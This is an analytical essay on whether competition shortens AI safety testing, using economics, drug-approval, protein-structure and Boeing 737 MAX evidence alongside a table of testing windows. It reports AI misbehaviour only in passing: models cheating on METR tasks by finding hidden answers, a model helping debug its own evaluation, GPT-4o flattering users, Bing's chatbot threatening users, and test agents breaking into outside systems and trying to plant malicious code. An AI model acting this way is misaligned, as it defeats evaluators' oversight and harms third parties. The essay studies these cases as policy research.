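A hypothetical example shows how quickly a head start could fade. Suppose an early launch gives one developer 60% of today's customers and its equally good rival 40%, and each month 4% of customers choose again at random between the two. After a year, the early developer would have about 56% of the original customers. If the market had also tripled and new customers chose at random, its overall share would be about 52%.

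Slower growth would preserve more of the lead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October 2026. If the market grew at that rate for a year, the early developer's share would be about 55%. One month doesn't establish a trend, but a maturing market would make existing customers more valuable and *k* larger.

The starting figure of 60% is an assumption, probably a generous one for a lead of a few weeks, since new models seem to take few customers from rivals. But customers who leave do not really choose at random, and some may go back to the brand they know. For one model that launches a few weeks early, a *k* between 0.50 and 0.55 seems most consistent with the evidence. In the earlier examples, a *k* in that range would lead a developer to shorten a test but would not make skipping one worthwhile.

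For a new product category, the older market data suggest a value nearer 0.6, with a wide margin of error. Consumers might push the figure up, while rapid improvement in the technology pulls it down. For AI that automates research, there are no market data, and the value could be anywhere from one half to almost one. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, also finds it very uncertain how the market for AI models will develop, including how much of it will go to cheap models that are merely good enough.

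### Why managers may act on a larger *k*

Developers choose launch dates based on their estimate of *k*, which may be too high. The history managers know is biased in the same way as the PIMS database. Everyone in the industry knows about ChatGPT's success, but few people remember early products that failed. People also tend to remember successful firms, such as Xerox, as pioneers even when they were not, which makes being first look like the cause of their success.

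The losses from waiting are also easier to see than the benefits of testing. A rival's launch appears in the news within hours and in adoption figures within weeks, but nobody can count the customers a company would have lost to a fault that testers found and fixed. Managers preparing for a stock-market listing have another reason to care about the next few months of sales, even if the advantage of launching first is gone a year later.

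Fear of missing out can spread between companies. Choi and colleagues quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who in 2023 described companies that felt they needed generative AI for its own sake. Kurian was talking about adopting AI, not launching models, but a manager who sees competitors hurrying to launch may conclude that they know something about the value of being first.

A manager may also have a sound reason to act on a larger *k*. Golder and Tellis note that a small chance of long-term dominance can justify the risks of pioneering if the reward is large enough. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that *k* is 0.52 and a 10% chance that the winner will take the whole market. The average is about 0.57, which is more than three times as far above one half as 0.52 is. The increase comes from the 10% estimate, which the manager can't confirm or refute with past sales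 or customer surveys.

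## What hurried launches did in other fields

Scientists race to publish first, and economists have measured how much a team in structural biology loses by coming second and how much it fears losing. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams did their work and scores its technical quality. Few fields keep such records, so structural biology offers unusually good evidence of how racing affects the quality of work.

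### What coming second costs a scientist

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams deposited the same structure before a rival's version became public. The archive keeps each structure secret until about the time of publication, so most losing teams had nearly finished before they knew they had a rival. It was hard to predict the winner from the teams' experience or reputation.

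The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, so the winner got 56% of the pair's combined citations and the loser 44%. If citations are the prize, *k* is 0.56, just above the range that seems plausible for an AI model launched a few weeks early. But this figure leaves out some of the harm of losing, since the scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations.

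Reputation also affected how citations were split. A well-known lab took 65% when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure lab took only 46% when it beat a well-known one. A little-known AI developer might likewise gain nothing by launching just before a famous rival.

Scientists greatly overestimated the risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the archive's records was 3%. The biologists also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, which implies a *k* of about 0.71. If managers at AI companies overestimate the risk to the same degree, they will hurry much more than the market justifies.

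### How competition changes the work

Hill and Stein's companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines how the threat of losing affects the research itself. They predicted how many citations the structure of each of about 20,000 proteins would attract, based on facts known before the work began. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

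Promising proteins drew more rivals, with about 10% ending up in a recorded race, compared with 6% of unpromising ones. Teams also finished the structures of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a rough guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For a stronger check, Hill and Stein compared other labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while other labs spent less time. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, the difference between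 them reflects competition. On that basis, competition shortened work on promising proteins by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered the quality of the resulting structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

That assumption is the main weakness, because the structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins. The measure of time also starts when a team collects its data, so it misses earlier work. However, the result can't be due to careless scientists choosing the most promising proteins, because the same lab leaders produced lower-quality structures for promising proteins than for less promising ones.

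The loss of quality can affect drug design, which generally requires structures with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer. About 35% of the ordinary labs' structures fell short of that.

A 20% reduction is much smaller than in Qi's corrected model, where a *k* of 0.55 cut development time by more than half. But firms in that model know they have a rival, while even the most promising proteins had only about a one-in-ten chance of a recorded race. Structural biologists also keep their progress secret, which tends to slow a race. Their behaviour is a better guide to the effect of a somewhat higher chance of a rival than to the effect of knowing there is one.

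Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those who were told that a rival was very unlikely said they would spend 17 months finishing it, while those who were told that a rival was very likely said they would spend 11. But the second group's scores on a list of planned quality checks were only 3.4% lower, and 5% to 10% lower for the most important checks, such as repeating key experiments.

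The scientists either expected to save most of the time in a race by cutting work other than testing, or did not like to admit that they would skip checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that competition shortened planned work in every field it covered, although only about 8% of those invited completed it.

Structural biologists once had a custom to prevent rushing. A team that had grown crystals of a protein, an early and uncertain step, could announce it, and others would usually leave that team to work out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals have since promised not to penalize a paper because a rival published shortly before, which reduces the advantage of publishing first instead of asking scientists to ignore it.

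### Review deadlines for new drugs

Drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide evidence about haste under a deadline, with no rival involved. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees to hire more reviewers, and in return it has promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. For drugs that meet an urgent need, it is six months.

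*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once review deadlines applied, urgent drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. Approvals had not bunched this way before 1992.

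They then followed 337 of the drugs approved under the deadlines. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in a review, when staff settle the warnings on a drug's label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, though the evidence was weaker for drugs approved just before the deadline. AI developers face a similar risk because attack tests of finished safeguards also come last.

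The FDA disputed an earlier version of the finding, which Carpenter and two co-authors had published in 2008. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records also had errors. The original study had found serious safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% (of 88 drugs) and 5% (of 226).

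Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result a great deal. An FDA official said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's figures only 28% were approved then, so the two sides seem to have disagreed even about which drugs counted as hurried.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the longer study's data and added other factors that could affect safety. They found that the link between deadlines and later problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics had an interest in the outcome, but their objection is reasonable. A drug with worrying trial results may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and cause more problems after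 approval, even if nobody hurries. The deadlines fairly clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs, but it is much less clear that they made those drugs more dangerous.

### Rushing before the holidays

Agencies also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice the share it would have if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States alone, the figure was 15.1%, according to the American Economic Association. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before each country's major holidays.

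Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that agencies had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to officials hurrying to meet internal targets before a natural break in the calendar.

The holiday evidence avoids one weakness of the FDA study. Reviewers often need until the deadline, which is counted from the date the company applies, to finish a difficult application, but there is no obvious reason they would finish it just before a national holiday. Companies might still time their applications so that decisions on certain kinds of drug fall in December. Reports of side effects are also a rough measure, because doctors report only some of them and can't always tell whether the drug was the cause.

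In a policy brief on the same research, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before they go on sale. Both ideas could apply inside an AI company, where a launch event or the end of a financial quarter could shorten testing even if no rival were close.

### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies often launch products with known faults and repair them afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). Writing a software patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, so the cost per customer is lower in a large market. A company with a large market therefore launches earlier, with more bugs, and repairs them later. A carmaker has less reason to do so because the cost of a recall rises with every car sold.

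In their model, a company without rivals launches later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers benefit from getting the software early, but the company can't charge them for all of that benefit, so it has too little reason to hurry. This conclusion would be weaker if launching earlier also exposed people who gain nothing from the product to harm.

Competition can speed up repairs. Different companies' products often share a security flaw because they use the same code or design. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues found that companies released patches sooner when more of their rivals had the same flaw. Affected companies in other markets had a similar effect, so rivalry was not the only cause. One company's patch can alert attackers to a flaw, which puts pressure on every other company that has it. The study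 measured how quickly companies fixed known flaws, so it doesn't show whether competition led them to ship more flaws.

Whether an early launch is reasonable depends on how much harm a fault causes before it is fixed and how much continues afterward. Suppose launching early brings society benefits worth $20 million, but there is an even chance of a fault that causes $1 million of harm a day. If the developer finds and fixes the fault everywhere within 10 days, the expected harm is $5 million and launching early is worthwhile. If half the copies stay in use without the fix for the rest of the year, the expected harm rises to about $94 million.

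An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers is like the first case. An open-weight model is like the second, and someone who wants to misuse a downloaded copy also has good reason to refuse the fix.

Even when repair is possible, it can be slow and expensive. In structural biology, later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. But improving a structure usually means starting again with new crystals, which costs roughly $120,000, and the first improvement came an average of 3.1 years after the original. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, although some of it would have been necessary even without races. An AI developer faces a similar problem if a fault comes from training, because a filter may hide the fault without removing it and retraining takes time.

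For harm that no patch can undo, such as a death, the only useful repair is one made before anybody is hurt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its competing 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. It also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, a version Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved that version, the 737 MAX, the following month.

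The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

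After an 18-month investigation, the US House transportation committee concluded in its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure. The company responded by trying to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production.

Much of this pressure concerned pilot training. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the sessions. Boeing employees noted in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The company later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

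The committee found causes other than the schedule. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not report this to the FAA. Some Boeing employees checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which gave them a conflict of interest. The committee also criticized FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

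In their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned the design of MCAS and the lack of information for pilots. Others had little to do with Boeing's schedule. A repair company had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, maintenance staff had not properly checked it after fitting it, and the records of an earlier flight did not fully describe the problem.

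Pressure from Airbus probably affected the design of the 737 MAX more than the length of its testing. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017, more than five years after the board's decision to build it, and deliveries began that year, as Boeing had originally announced. Boeing saved time and money mainly by adapting an old aircraft and by keeping MCAS out of pilot training, where its dangers might have come to light. An AI developer could similarly give its testers plenty of time but leave an awkward question out of the tests.

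Boeing also hurried, even though it was already behind Airbus, whose A320neo entered service more than a year before the 737 MAX. Airlines order aircraft years before delivery and keep them for decades, so Boeing was still losing sales to Airbus while it designed the 737 MAX. In the basic preemption game, by contrast, the follower takes as long as it would have taken alone. AI companies that negotiate long contracts before a model is ready could be in a position similar to Boeing's.

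The months between the two crashes show the danger of relying on fixing problems after launch. After the first crash, Boeing began work on a software fix and the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a false activation. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, before the fix was ready. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

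The 737 MAX crashes are a single case, so they can't show how often competition leads to disaster. The committee knew about the crashes when it investigated, and decisions that seem reckless afterwards may be common on projects that end well. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. The inquiry makes a strong case that rivalry contributed to the accidents, but it can't show that Boeing would have designed MCAS, the flight-control software involved, safely without that rivalry.

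### What carries over to AI

Rivalry makes a product less safe only if it leads the developer to spend less time or effort on the work, and this leaves more faults in the product. The drug studies concern only the second step, because the FDA had a deadline but no competitor. They are more relevant to outside evaluators of AI models, who may have to report whatever they have found by a fixed date. Hill and Stein's research covers both steps and has a comparison group, so it is the best evidence here that a race lowers quality.

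Scientists, however, are rarely sued over a poor protein structure, whereas the threat of damages and lost customers should make an AI company more careful. That threat works only if people notice the harm and trace it to the model. Airliner crashes are impossible to hide, and investigators can usually recover a recording of the flight. But someone who loses money to fraud may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. Developers lose little from faults that stay hidden, so competition could be especially harmful where faults are hard to detect.

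The possible harm also varies much more in AI than in structural biology. A hurried chatbot may only give worse answers, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths. Hill and Stein measured an average fall in quality across thousands of structures. We can't use that average to estimate how much shorter testing raises the chance of a rare disaster, which may depend on a single missed fault.

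AI developers have an advantage over drug companies and aircraft makers because they can watch how people use a model running on their own servers, restrict it within hours and release it to a few users first. These controls make a shorter test easier to justify for faults that appear early and do limited damage. But monitoring doesn't help if a fault shows no sign until it causes a disaster.

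## How long AI models have been tested before launch

Developers seldom disclose how long they tested a model themselves, but system cards and outside testers' reports often give the dates when outsiders had access. Readers can use those dates to check whether testing periods have become shorter since 2023. It is harder to show that competition caused any shortening, and much of the evidence that it did comes from unnamed employees.

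### The first chatbot race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft unveiled one for its Bing search engine the next day. A Google advertisement showed an answer from Bard that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8. Bing's chatbot wrote that it loved a New York Times columnist and threatened other users, mostly in long conversations. On February 17, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

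Google didn't open Bard to the public until March 21. Bloomberg reported the following month that a Google manager had overruled staff who judged that Bard wasn't ready. The manager said a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

Few later cases show so clearly that a rival made a developer rush, since both companies moved within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and a day apart. But the length of testing was only part of the problem. Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and OpenAI had begun recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 the previous August. Months of work on the model did not prevent the trouble, possibly because Microsoft had built it into a different product with its own instructions and a live search engine.

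### The record since GPT-4

Most of the testing windows in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to search system cards and testers' reports and then spot-checked the results. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The "UK institute" is the AI Security Institute, and the "US institute" is its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The fourth column lists only known launches by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

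| Model and launch date | Outside testers' access | Who says so | Rival launch within a week | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 14, 2023 | Recruiting began seven months earlier; length not stated | System card | Claude, same day | Launch day |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | About 2.5 months | Inferred from system card | Gemini 1.5 Flash, next day | Aug 8, 2024 |
| o1-preview, Sept 12, 2024 | METR: 6 days | METR | – | Launch day |
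| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 24, 2025 | METR: about a week | METR | GPT-4.5, 3 days later | Launch day |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 27, 2025 | METR: 7 days | System card | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 days earlier | Launch day |
| o3, Apr 16, 2025 | METR: 15 days or three weeks | System card; METR | Gemini 2.5 Flash, next day | Launch day |
| GPT-5, Aug 7, 2025 | METR: 4 weeks | METR | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days earlier | Launch day |
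| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 29, 2025 | UK institute: 7 days at most | System card | Sora 2 (video), next day | Launch day |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 19, 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | METR | Gemini 3 Pro, 1 day earlier | Launch day |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; US institute: a week | System card | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 5 days earlier | Launch day |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; US institute: a week | System card | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | Launch day |
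| GPT-5.5, Apr 23, 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | System card | – | Launch day |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | UK institute: "compressed"; length not stated | System card | – | Launch day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9, 2026 | METR: length not stated | METR | – | June 26, 2026 (limited preview) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by Sept 10, 2026 | UK institute: none | Financial Times | – | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | Not stated | – | – | 2026 |

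The time outside testers had before launch fell sharply between May and September 2024. They worked on GPT-4o for months, but for later models they have had between three working days and four weeks, with no clear trend. METR had six days for o1-preview in 2024, and SecureBio had eight for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The EU's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate. GPT-5 is the only model since September 2024 for which an outside tester is known to have had that long, and METR did its work on GPT-5 in three weeks.

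Shorter testing windows also don't consistently coincide with rival launches. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out the day after Gemini 3 Pro, but only six days to test o1-preview, which had no close rival launch. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition shortens testing, because a developer reacts to rival launches it fears, whether or not they happen. The largest developers also release models so often that many launches fall near another by chance.

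The table leaves out every model whose developer disclosed nothing useful, which is why Google is almost absent. In its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google said only that outsiders had access for "a number of weeks". It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published the model card about three weeks later.

### Six months for GPT-4 and days for o3

The best-known claim that testing periods have become shorter comes from a Financial Times report of April 11, 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be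 getting more cautious as its models became more capable. The sources blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

They also had reason to think that testing time mattered. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which quotes no timetable from OpenAI. A former employee called it bad practice to test unfinished versions, but the company defended this by saying they were nearly identical to the final models.

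The comparison between six months and a few days exaggerates the change. The whole process for GPT-4 took six months, while "days" is how long some individual testers had. OpenAI first showed o3 in December 2024, with what *o3, Oh My* describes as a public safety-testing phase, and launched a different version almost four months later. METR's part of the testing took 15 days according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR.

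METR was still unhappy with the result. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around it. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. So the Financial Times' sources were probably right that some testing was unfinished, even though o3's total testing period was much longer than a few days.

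GPT-4o had caused a similar dispute a year earlier. OpenAI launched it the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside red-teamers had started about ten weeks before the launch and continued until late June, more than a month after it, so the time spent on one kind of test may not show how long another took.

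Even an exact number of days can overstate the time available. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a day-by-day account:

- On November 4, 2025, it received an early version of the model.
- On November 7, it received another version, which OpenAI later told it to treat as final.
- On November 12, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally run its tests again.
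- On November 14, it sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR collected all its published results after the bug notice, except those clearly labelled as coming from an early version. It nominally had a two-week window, but only two days between the notice and the draft.

### A system card that mentions time pressure

Anthropic admitted to time pressure in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, Anthropic's staff were short of time and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have used this to influence the measurement of its own abilities.

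Outside testers were short of time too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second two days later. miclchen notes that Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Anthropic had already said that the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 was arranged at "fairly short notice".

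The card is good evidence that time was short, but it doesn't explain why. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, which suggests a race but doesn't prove there was one. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review of the card, attributes the lack of time partly to the pace of Anthropic's own releases, which came only a month or two apart. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by 73 days, and a testing window of 20 business days would have taken up almost 40% of that interval.

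In the earlier formula, such a delay raises both the risk of losing a first-mover advantage and *C*, the cost of waiting even without a rival. Competition probably still matters, because it is one reason developers replace their models so often.

More time with the existing tests would have added little to the assessment of Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate research.

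### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the model had been in development for a long time and that the code red wasn't the reason for its launch date.

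The memo shows that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but not that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for less time. Moving staff from other projects can speed up a launch without shortening any test. The employees who asked for a delay may also have wanted better performance rather than more safety checks.

The episode does not fit the basic preemption game well, because OpenAI hurried after Google had launched, as Boeing did after Airbus. Customers were comparing the two companies' models every day, so OpenAI could lose sales each week that its model was weaker.

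### Other reasons for a short window

OpenAI's point about automation has become stronger since 2025, because two of its automated methods don't need a long testing window. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, the company ran automated attacks that used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI processor, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Ten thousand A100s could finish that work in about three days. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymized conversations with an older model, had the new one write the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically.

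But automated tests can produce results that people have to interpret, and faster computers don't remove that work. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by finding the hidden answers. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

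A second innocent explanation is that each new model differs less from the last. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR treated the new model as a small improvement on one it had already judged low-risk, which made a lighter test easier to justify. Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 4.8, which it considered no more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

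This reasoning is sound for a single small step, but small steps add up. By METR's standard method, time horizons grew about fivefold in less than 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the comparison is rough because METR has doubts about the newer figure. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss how much the series has changed overall.

Developers also reuse old results. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a critical post, quotes OpenAI's explanation for not repeating its safety tests on the "Pro" setting of GPT-5. OpenAI considered the existing results a good substitute because the setting ran the same underlying model with more computing power. Reusing results saves time and adds little risk if the extra computing power changes only how often the model succeeds, but the risk is greater if it lets the model do something dangerous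 that it could not do before.

These explanations probably account for part of the fall from months to days. They don't explain the cases in which testers said they had not finished, including METR with o3, Apollo with Opus 4.6 and the UK institute with Fable 5. Many insiders blame rivalry, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition that cites "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition concerns the pace of AI development in general, so it is better evidence that developers feel pressure than it is for any particular claim about testing.

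### When developers waited

Some developers have delayed launches despite having close rivals. On July 12, 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to allow more safety tests, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. OpenAI released it on August 5. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so a missed fault would have been unusually harmful. The company had also delayed the model in June, but to use a research breakthrough.

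On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It published a full system card but gave access only to selected organizations. In June, it released the more restricted Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

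Anthropic could wait because it was well ahead in this area. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on software, Mythos Preview scored 74.2%, while OpenAI's best model that April, GPT-5.5, scored 47.9%. OpenAI did not come close until late June, when it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 73.5%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can use a large lead for safety, and Anthropic's lead of nearly three months is a good example. Restricted access also hurt Anthropic less than silence would have, because it could still work with important customers and show investors what it had built.

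OpenAI's decision to slow down GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain by a lead over competitors. About four weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored within one point of Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so the companies were nearly level. Two events led to the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into other companies' systems, though Axios reported that Astra was not involved. OpenAI's own tests also suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

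OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. OpenAI also began monitoring the models' use of tools much more widely, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitored. When it was ready to release Astra, it limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

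The Astra case is the best evidence that developers sometimes pause despite competition. The break-in had made the harm from carelessness obvious, which raises *B*, the losses a developer expects to avoid by testing. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.6 only weeks before, so it had a new product to sell while it waited. But much of the pause affected training and internal experiments, so we can't infer from it how many extra days testers had with the finished model.

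### Whether a longer test would have caught the faults

More testing time would probably have helped with Bing's chatbot. Users found its strange behaviour within days by having long conversations with it, and testers could have done the same. Catching Bard's mistake about the telescope only required someone to check the advertisement.

The clearest counterexample is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users so much that it praised bad ideas and harmful decisions. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results. Running the same tests for another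 month would have changed little, because OpenAI needed a test for flattery and more willingness to act on its testers' doubts.

It is less clear whether longer testing would have made Fable 5 safer at launch. With more days to test, the UK institute would probably have found more weaknesses, but Anthropic might not have fixed them before release, since it regarded some jailbreaks as unavoidable.

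Limited access may hinder testing for hidden misalignment more than limited time does. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, but worried that a later model might have learned to hide it. Outsiders can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release test of any length, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Harm before launch

The July break-in happened during a test, so longer pre-release testing would not have prevented it. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. It later tried those safeguards on the same behaviour and concluded that they would have stopped the break-in, Axios reported.

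Outside testers have had similar trouble. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test (about 8%), the UK institute recorded a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person rejected it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards. Twice as many runs under the same conditions would probably have led to about twice as many incidents, so testers need a secure test environment before they need more time.

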